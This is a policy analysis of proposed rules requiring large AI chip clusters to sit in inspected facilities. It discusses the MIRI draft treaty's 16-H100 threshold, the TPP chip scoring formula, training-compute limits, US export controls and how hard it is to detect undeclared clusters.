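# Which AI Computing Must Be in a Monitored Facility and Which May Stay on Personal Hardware

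## The rule, the hardware and the units

Some proposals to limit dangerous AI development would put large groups of AI chips into facilities open to outside inspection and leave ordinary personal computers alone. An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Any such rule needs a legal boundary, or line, between hardware that must be in a monitored facility and hardware that need not be.

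*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would cap the size of AI training runs and inspect every "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The team describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study, and says that its members are not policymakers and do not know international law well. The MIRI draft is still useful to someone drafting a rule, because it contains definitions they can test against real hardware.

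### Why the rule attaches to chips

Scher and colleagues would have preferred a rule that names the dangerous AI systems, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They base the rule instead on the amount of computing that goes into the model. This can be estimated in advance, and training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

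Software is hard to control because a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can make another. By the same team's count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its proposed training limit by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them have released, or will release, the files openly. The team concedes that no agreement could now stop people from using these models, but one could stop people from modifying them heavily, because that, like training, takes a lot of chips.

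AI chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and perhaps two or three of its plants can run the production process behind most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines those plants depend on. Two or three firms dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives these bottlenecks as the reason to regulate hardware first.

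Chips are easier to track than files, provided that someone records where they go. New chips are easy to count because they come from few suppliers, but this helps much less once chips have changed hands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. US Commerce Department agents investigated it for months for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added the company to its list of restricted foreign firms. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Malaysia, where Megaspeed has a subsidiary, had no details that month of the customers in China that its data centres serve. Nobody had previously required the operators to disclose them.

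### What a monitored facility is

A monitored facility is a declared site where an outside authority can check which chips are present and what their operators use them for. In the MIRI draft agreement, the authority is a technical body set up by the coalition. Each member government would give it a register of the chips in every covered cluster, listing their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors must be able to reach the site, and Scher and colleagues suggest that they should be able to do so within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

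Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are doing. To monitor their use, the authority could station inspectors on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power draw, heat and network traffic. It could also have the operator declare its workloads, then rerun some of them to check the declaration. If none of these measures gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

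The government would not need to own the facilities or the chips. A company with a large data centre could keep ownership of both and leave the chips where they are. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do with rented machines. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome. Their judgment seems fair for a firm that already rents its computing, but less so for one that bought its own machines to keep its data on site.

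Chips would be gathered in one place because present chips lack security features that would let an authority check them reliably from a distance. The team expects robust features to take another two to five years to develop. Once they exist, the same checks might no longer require the chips to be in a particular building.

### Training, running, and two units that look alike

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to improve its performance. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training includes post-training, the later rounds that adapt a finished model to new tasks. Running a model, also called inference, means using its parameters without changing them, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question.

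The MIRI draft agreement restricts training but leaves most running of existing models unrestricted. Both activities can use the same chips. An inspector who finds a thousand H100s in a hall learns how much training the owner could do but not whether any is happening, so monitoring a facility involves more than counting its chips.

Two easily confused units describe the computing involved. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic steps in a training run and so measures its size. FLOP/s is a chip's speed, the number of those steps it can do each second.

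An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they average less than their peak. At half the peak, a rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, an H100 does 495 trillion operations a second, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds.

That is a very small part of the computation in a modern training run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A single H100 running at half its peak speed would take about 192 years to do that much computation. A thousand H100s would take about 70 days, if they lost no efficiency by working together.

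A limit on training is measured in FLOP and a limit on hardware in FLOP/s, so the hardware's speed determines how long a run takes to reach the training limit. Hardware below the hardware limit is not monitored, but if it is slow enough, its owner cannot finish a forbidden run within any useful period. The draft's limit on unmonitored chips therefore supports its limit on training.

### The score of a chip

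A chip's speed in FLOP/s is higher when the numbers it works on have fewer bits. The H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a seller and a regulator could both correctly quote speeds for the same chip that differ by a factor of two.

US export-control officials deal with this through a score, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers. The version in the MIRI draft agreement reads:

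TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. "Non-sparse" means the figure excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. The H100 performs 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion operations, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a score of 15,840. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score is the same.

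An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, or a TPP of 15,840. A chip with a TPP of 7,920 counts as half of one, and a group of chips counts as the sum of its members. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, an online version of the treaty's definitions, uses the same figures. The TPP of one H100 is easy to confuse with the combined speed of sixteen H100s, which is 15,840 trillion FLOP/s. The numbers match only because one H100's speed is multiplied by 16 bits in the first case and by 16 chips in the second. The TPP of sixteen H100s is 253,440.

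In November 2026 the US government set a legal threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents, for certain foreign data centres. TPP is a rough measure because it leaves out memory and networking. Scher and colleagues accept that these affect training but judge that they matter less than speed.

### From a home PC to a data centre

MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and that sixteen H100s are about the size of the cluster in a well-funded university lab. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025. The rest of the range below is calculated by assuming that chips run at half their 16-bit peak and that the workstation has four times the hardware of a home PC.

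| Hardware | H100-equivalents | TPP | FLOP in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home PC | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1,600 to 5,300 | 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Workstation with four gaming cards | 0.4 to 1.3 | 6,300 to 21,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ to 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 126,720 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Cluster of a well-funded university lab | 16 | 253,440 | 6.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Data centre with 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 158 million | 4.3 × 10²³ |
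| Data centre with 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The smallest and largest entries in the table are easy to classify. A home PC would need centuries to complete a run that the largest data centre could in principle finish within a day, so hardly anyone proposes inspecting home PCs. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they are so big and use so much electricity. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips would still be fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

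Hardware between the clear cases is hard to write a rule for, partly because it does not divide into distinct kinds. Gaming cards, the graphics cards sold to consumers for personal computers, share much of their design with the data-centre chips that Nvidia sells for servers, since drawing a scene and training a model both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. Several gaming cards in a workstation can match the rated performance of one H100, a data-centre chip. A researcher may have bought the cards for that reason, while someone else may use an identical machine to edit films.

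The definition of AI chips in the MIRI draft agreement does not resolve this. It covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations", but also hardware with another original purpose that someone can effectively repurpose, and it leaves the precise wording to an annex. The team admits that there is no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and relies on total capacity instead. The document also says that inspectors at a chip plant could easily tell AI chips from others by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiply parts. That works for smartphone chips, the example it gives. Nvidia's gaming cards would meet half of the description, because they have matrix-multiply parts too but use a different type of memory. US export rules face the same overlap and have a separate provision for gaming cards.

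### What the law requires now

No country now requires AI chips to be in monitored facilities. The nearest existing and planned rules have other aims.

Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries on a restricted list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping certain foreign actors from using US-based computing power against US security and foreign policy interests. The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who its customers are and who controls them. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre later takes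 on such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule governs who may use the chips, and it does not require an American company with the same chips in an American warehouse to admit an inspector.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the government had never enforced. Drafters can therefore no longer cite the Diffusion Rule as current law.

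Congress has considered going further with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to carry or come with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) lists periodic on-site audits as one option. Rehman, who disclaims any legal background, objects that an owner who can foresee an audit can move the chips beforehand. Lau and colleagues report that on 1 December 2026 lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include provisions of the bill in the annual defence act.

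Malaysia is closer to monitoring the sites themselves. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister spoke of such a law in November. Operators would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import, but The Straits Times reports that the requirement would cover only GPUs under US export controls. The government expects to bring a separate data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

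The MIRI draft depends on agreement between Washington and Beijing. Their talks in November 2026 dealt with ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share testing methods, which is far short of inspecting each other's chips. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) adds that an emergency mechanism for reporting serious incidents, which the two sides had discussed in September, was not yet working.

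The evidence on where to put the line therefore comes from draft agreements that no government has adopted, and from export-control and reporting rules that draw similar lines for other purposes. Experience with an export rule can show whether companies can apply a TPP threshold to real equipment, but it shows little about how often inspectors would find a hidden cluster or what a university would lose by moving its machines.

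### The decisions in order

A drafter first decides how much computing a person or organisation may hold without an inspector. That limit needs a unit, so the drafter then decides how to measure a chip and whether total processing performance (TPP) is a good enough measure. The next decision is how to count gaming cards, because millions of people own them and a rule that counts them the same way as server chips may reach people whom nobody meant to regulate.

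The aggregation rule is the part of the definition that determines which chips count together. Without it, an owner could split a large cluster between two rooms and stay under the limit in each.

Once these are settled, anyone can work out whether a given set of hardware falls above or below the line, and the drafter can turn to duties. Owners above the line need to know how their chips get into a monitored facility and who will be able to see the data on them. For owners below it, the drafter has to choose between requiring nothing and requiring something light, such as a record of large purchases. Finally, the drafter has to decide who may move the line, and on what evidence, as chips become faster and developers learn to train the same model with less computing.

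## Setting how much computing may go unmonitored

A drafter has to derive the limit from the purpose of the rule, because the hardware itself is no different at 17 chips than at 15. The MIRI draft agreement is meant to stop certain training runs, so its hardware limit depends on how large a run the coalition wants to prevent and how long the owner of unmonitored chips would need to complete one. The drafter then has to check who owns that many chips and whether inspectors could find an undeclared group of them.

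### The limits on training

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned must report the run before it starts and give the coalition's technical body access to the code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

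A separate ban, which Scher and colleagues wrote for existing models, covers post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts any further training of an existing model as post-training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the figures. The main difficulty in setting them is that nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. Researchers can forecast how much better a model will predict text with more training computing, as long as the methods and data stay the same. But both keep improving, and the forecasts don't show when a model will gain a particular ability, such as doing AI research by itself.

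The team therefore set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat below the computing used for models that it considers not yet dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Setting the limit below existing models leaves some room for methods to improve before an agreement takes effect, which the team imagines happening in one to two years. The team still calls the limit a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough to produce superintelligence with the methods and data available at the time.

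The lower limit, 10²² FLOP, has a more practical basis. Models trained with this amount of computing have so far appeared harmless, and Scher and colleagues think hobbyists are unlikely to use that much by accident. By monitoring training runs between the two limits, the technical body would also see whether developers were getting more out of the same amount of computing despite the draft's ban on research into better methods.

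### From a training limit to a number of chips

The number of chips follows from a short calculation:

time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

Scher and colleagues assume that the owner trains in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 has a peak speed of about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, and gets half of that, or 990 trillion, in practice. Sixteen H100s then do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 7.3 days. The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times higher, so reaching it takes 731 days, or two years.

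The same calculation gives the times below for other cluster sizes. It assumes that clusters lose no efficiency as they get larger, so the real times for the largest would be somewhat longer.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
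| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

With 100 chips, an owner could complete a forbidden run in under four months, which a determined cheat might well accept. A two-year wait is harder to accept. Scher and colleagues call it "somewhat impractical", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team adds that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and that somebody might notice it. Neither document explains why the wait should be two years. A five-year wait would require a limit of about six H100s, and a one-year wait would allow 32.

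The line at 16 H100s gives much better protection against new models than against heavy modification of old ones, which may be the easier route for a cheat. An owner with 16 unmonitored H100s could exceed the post-training limit in 73 days, using an openly released model that somebody else had paid to train. Scher and colleagues omit this time when they defend the number 16, although they give the times to the lowest and highest limits. To make reaching the post-training limit take two years as well, the drafter would have to lower the line to 1.6 H100-equivalents, which a workstation with four of Nvidia's fastest gaming cards would already exceed.

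### Why 16, and why not eight

Besides the fit with the training limits, Scher and colleagues give three reasons for setting the limit at 16 chips. They think 16 is low enough that whatever an owner could train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, provided the agreement also bans research into better methods. They expect the limit to affect few hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also expect small clusters to be hard to find, and say they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

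The judgment about risk covers only training models, not running them. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, estimated that running a frontier-capable model takes at least eight to sixteen GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models, which divide the network into specialised parts and use only some at a time, could need 72 or more. By that estimate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could run some very capable models if their developers had released the files.

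The draft accepts this because it treats existing models as safe to run. In a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) said that the limit would have to be different if developers had already trained dangerous models. The *Considerations* document notes that AI companies had recently begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. If a model like that became freely available, two years of training time would be irrelevant. The drafter would need to know how many chips it takes to run the model, which could be fewer than 16.

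Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a limit of eight GPUs in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty draft that Scher described in August 2025 also set the limit at eight H100-equivalents, which he priced at $200,000 to $300,000. By November the team had doubled the limit to 16. A footnote to the book's online version of the treaty acknowledges that this is twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" but says it is probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues allow that the technical body might have to lower the limit back to eight.

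Manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight, so the practical choice is between allowing one unmonitored server and allowing two. A limit of eight would double the time needed for a forbidden training run from two years to four, and forbidden post-training would take 146 days. It would also cover the well-funded university lab, whose cluster of about 16 H100s falls just outside the present definition. The lab would have to send its second server away or submit both to monitoring. That is a real burden in exchange for two more years of delay on a run that few people would attempt on such hardware anyway. A limit of eight makes more sense to a drafter who doubts that the research ban will work, because if the ban failed, the same chips could do more each year.

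### What $500,000 buys

The argument about hobbyists is based on the price of H100s, but the limit is set in TPP, which gaming cards supply much more cheaply. By Nvidia's published speeds, an RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so it takes 38 of them to exceed the limit of 253,440. At the list price of $1,999 when the card launched in January 2025, 38 cards cost about $76,000, less than a sixth of the figure in the draft.

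Dealers have often charged well above the list price, and the buyer also needs several computers to hold the cards. At three times the list price, the cards alone would still cost $228,000. Each card would have to cost more than $13,000 for the total to reach $500,000. A limit of eight H100-equivalents would allow 18 cards, worth about $36,000 at list price.

The price comparison makes gaming cards look better for training than they are. They have less memory than an H100 and slower connections to one another, so 38 of them would train a large model less efficiently than 16 H100s. The rule adds up rated performance, so this inefficiency would not allow an owner to have more cards. A revised version of the draft also limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster of these gaming cards would exceed the speed limit first, since 38 of them have 1,216 gigabytes.

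Private individuals would still have little to fear. Thirty-eight cards at 575 watts each draw about 22 kilowatts, more than anyone could run from ordinary household sockets, and Scher and colleagues are right that nobody reaches the threshold with a few old games consoles. But the $500,000 figure does not account for small organisations, such as an animation studio with a room of rendering machines, a university department that bought gaming cards to save money, or a small firm that rents them out. To spare these organisations, a drafter would need a separate provision for gaming cards or a higher threshold, because a figure based on the price of an H100 does not reliably exclude them.

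### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, examined in *How to Catch a GPU* how well existing methods would find undeclared clusters of different sizes, considering only specialised AI chips. They found that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if the owner makes no effort to hide it, and that the chance of detection drops sharply below that size.

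The difference comes largely from cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings with up to about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks unusual in satellite images.

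A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts.

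Electricity records have the same weakness. Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, as much as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of such customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 16 H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, nearly the same as the 38 gaming cards.

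Inspectors would therefore have to find small clusters through people and paperwork. Scher and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting, distributors' sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres, and ordinary police work. In his talk, Scher said he hoped most owners would be companies that either obey the law or employ someone willing to report them. He was unsure whether this would be enough for smaller sites.

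Sales records can show who owns most frontier AI chips, but not necessarily where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The two authors expect further work to account for much of the remainder but to leave about a million chips with no known owner, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres located only 15 percent of the total, although it did not try to cover smaller sites.

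Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information. They say intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they also cannot rule out that owners could actively hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Detectability is therefore a weak argument for setting the limit at 16 H100s in particular. MIRI's own *Considerations* document says that a cluster of 16 probably cannot be reliably monitored, and a cluster of 100 would be almost as hard to find. A drafter who put detection first would set the limit near 10,000, but an undeclared cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run in little more than a day. No limit is both low enough to make a forbidden run slow and high enough that inspectors could see a cluster of that size from outside. MIRI chose to make the run slow, and relies on reporting and records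 to find clusters that inspectors can't see. That should work tolerably well against companies and universities, which buy through normal channels and employ people who might talk, but much less well against a government that is hiding its own chips.

A higher limit would also not solve the problem if very little computing were enough to build a superintelligence. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough, one H100 could do the training in 28 hours, and no hardware limit that let people keep their own computers would prevent it. Setting a limit above 10²⁰ FLOP means assuming that dangerous training needs many more operations.

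### The objection that 16 is far too low

Critics can also argue that a limit of sixteen H100s is too strict. The largest training run known in late 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, each running at half its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, would need about 1,981 years to do as much, and they would not have enough memory for a model of that size. Since no run on that scale has yet caused a catastrophe, a limit might seem strict enough if unmonitored owners would need about fifty years to complete one. A limit of about 64 H100s would meet that standard even if better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth.

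Assuming 8-bit arithmetic, as MIRI does, shortens the 1,981 years to about 1,000, which hardly affects the argument. The better reply is that MIRI wants to prevent much smaller runs. Its ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the critic's figure, and 64 H100s would reach that threshold in six months. Both calculations are sound, but the two sides disagree about how large a training run must be to be dangerous.

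The critic assumes that danger starts somewhere beyond the largest models of 2025, and that methods will improve no more than tenfold while the agreement lasts. MIRI thinks nobody knows where danger starts, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. At that pace, methods would use up the critic's tenfold allowance in a little over two years.

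That reply is only partly convincing, because the draft also bans research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked, methods would improve slowly after the agreement took effect, and a tenfold allowance might last for decades. The case for 16 over 64 is strongest for someone who expects people to evade the research ban or the agreement to come late. Anyone who trusts the ban and believes the models of 2025 were safe has good reason to prefer 64, which would let a medium-sized research group with eight servers keep control of its machines.

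### Other proposals and their purposes

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared the limits in several proposed agreements. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, limits both training compute and hardware speed, as the MIRI draft does. So does *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A fourth proposal, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no hardware figure.

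The table converts the speeds into H100-equivalents, assuming that all the proposals count operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for an owner whose hardware has exactly the speed at which oversight begins.

| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Oversight of hardware begins (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 2 years |
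| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ | about 100 | 317 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ | about 1,000 | 32 years |

MIRI proposes the lowest hardware limit, but a cheat using that much unmonitored hardware could still complete a banned training run soonest, because MIRI's training ban is a thousand times lower than the other two. Aguirre and ControlAI would ban runs above about twice the size of the largest known in late 2025, which would stop developers from going much beyond the models of that time. They would also require licences for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI wants to keep new models below the existing frontier as a precaution. The choice between 16, 100 and 1,000 chips is therefore mostly a choice about how much further AI may advance.

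The hardware thresholds also trigger different duties. The Aguirre and ControlAI proposals require a licence for hardware above their lower speed limit, whereas the MIRI draft requires chips above its threshold to be in a monitored facility. A small organisation could manage a licence requirement at a level where losing its machines would be a serious burden, so a drafter cannot treat the thresholds as alternative values for the same rule. The Aguirre and ControlAI proposals also ban hardware above a second, much higher speed, equal to about 100,000 H100s for Aguirre and 10,000 for ControlAI. The MIRI draft sets no such maximum for a monitored facility.

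Governments have set even higher thresholds for more modest purposes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the US executive order on AI of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and a networking speed of 100 gigabits per second. The computing threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. It was adequate for the order's purpose, which was to tell the government who had very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

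The US export rule on remote access uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. If the same threshold were used here, an owner could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on unmonitored chips in about 15 days.

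## Measuring what a chip can do

A limit in H100-equivalents rates each chip by a single number, its total processing performance (TPP). AI work depends on the circuits that do the arithmetic, the memory that holds the model, and the links to other chips. Training a large model makes heavy use of all three. Running a model for one user depends mostly on memory, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

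A drafter can choose among five measures: TPP, performance density, memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory) and chip-to-chip bandwidth. Since 2022, US export-control officials have set limits on all of these except memory capacity, and Nvidia has designed chips to fit several of those limits.

### Peak arithmetic

Anyone can work out a chip's TPP from its data sheet, but only if TPP is precisely defined. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current formula after companies complained that the previous one used the word "operations" without defining it. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a chip's TPP is the highest result across all number formats the chip supports.

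People still make mistakes by starting from the wrong speed. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes the extra speed from skipping zeros, so the correct score is half of it multiplied by four, or 6,704. Treating it as an ordinary 8-bit speed would give 26,816. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the H100 a score of 7,912, half the correct value, because it halves a speed that already excluded the gain from skipping zeros.

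Rounding a chip's score can change whether a group of chips must be monitored. With a score of 5,285 each, 48 RTX 4090 cards exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 253,440, but with the 5,280 that Tom's Hardware gives, they equal the limit exactly and remain unmonitored.

The score applies to the finished product because the same chip design can run at different speeds. Nvidia's L4 server card scores 1,936, while a gaming card built on the same design scores about 2,560. US officials also score a circuit board with several chips as one unit, so a manufacturer can't get under a threshold by splitting a processor into smaller chips and mounting them on one board.

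TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, and an earlier American formula had a similar weakness. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials abandoned the old formula because it gave cheap systems built from ordinary microprocessors the same rating as specialised high-end machines. A drafter who uses TPP risks rating gaming cards the same as specialised AI chips.

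### Link speed, and why the US dropped it

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed requirement was meant to identify chips suited to large clusters, where thousands of processors constantly share results.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a chip for China that did arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Bureau concluded that chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the test. The document is confusing because the Bureau tells one commenter that it is keeping the measure. But the new control text has no such threshold, and both CSET and the law firm Baker McKenzie describe it as removed.

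Slow links between chips hinder training, but developers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips communicate less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A chip with slow links may therefore be useful in a large cluster, and a definition that exempts it gives manufacturers an easy way to avoid monitoring. Link speed is more useful for deciding whether separate machines form one cluster.

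### Performance density

The Bureau replaced the link test with performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic chips in square millimetres

The area includes the small caches on the processor but not separate memory stacks, and it counts only silicon made with the transistor designs used since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. The L4's area is 294 square millimetres, and its density is 6.6.

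The Bureau wanted to stop buyers from assembling many small data-centre chips that together matched a restricted one. Lowering the TPP threshold alone would also have covered old, inefficient chips, so the Bureau added a second test based on density, which is a chip's performance relative to its area. Data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 face lighter controls from a density of 3.2 and the strictest controls from 5.92. For those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, the lighter controls begin at 1.6.

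Nvidia designed to these numbers too. Tom's Hardware listed three chips planned for China shortly after the rule came out:

- The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, and a density of 2.9.
- The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.13, just below 3.2.
- The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, just below 1,600.

A manufacturer can lower a chip's density by switching off part of the processor while leaving the silicon in place. The H20 has roughly the same area as an H100 but about 15 percent of its score.

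Density is useful in an export rule because officials judge each chip separately. The MIRI draft adds up the chips in a cluster, so splitting the same performance among many small chips doesn't help an owner avoid the rule. Density would also be a poor way to separate gaming cards from server chips, since the RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 8.7, higher than the L4, a server chip.

### Memory bandwidth and the H20

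The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it faster (4,000 gigabytes per second versus 3,350).

This nearly reverses the ranking for running models. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. The H100 can do this at most 48 times a second, and the H20 at most 57 times. The H100 regains its advantage in training and when it answers many users at once, because it can then do more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters.

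Under the TPP limit alone, an owner could keep 107 H20s without monitoring. They would count as equal to 16 H100s, or two ordinary H100 servers, because their total rated arithmetic is about the same. But they would have 10,272 gigabytes of memory, eight times as much as the H100s, and would be a serious installation for running AI models.

Manufacturers can also stay under a bandwidth limit by fitting slower memory without reducing the chip's arithmetic speed. Such a chip would answer a single user more slowly but could still be good at training. Memory bandwidth therefore works better as a measure alongside TPP than as a replacement for it.

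### The January 2026 thresholds

In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required licences to export to China the H20 and other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. Nine months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), that included memory bandwidth alongside TPP.

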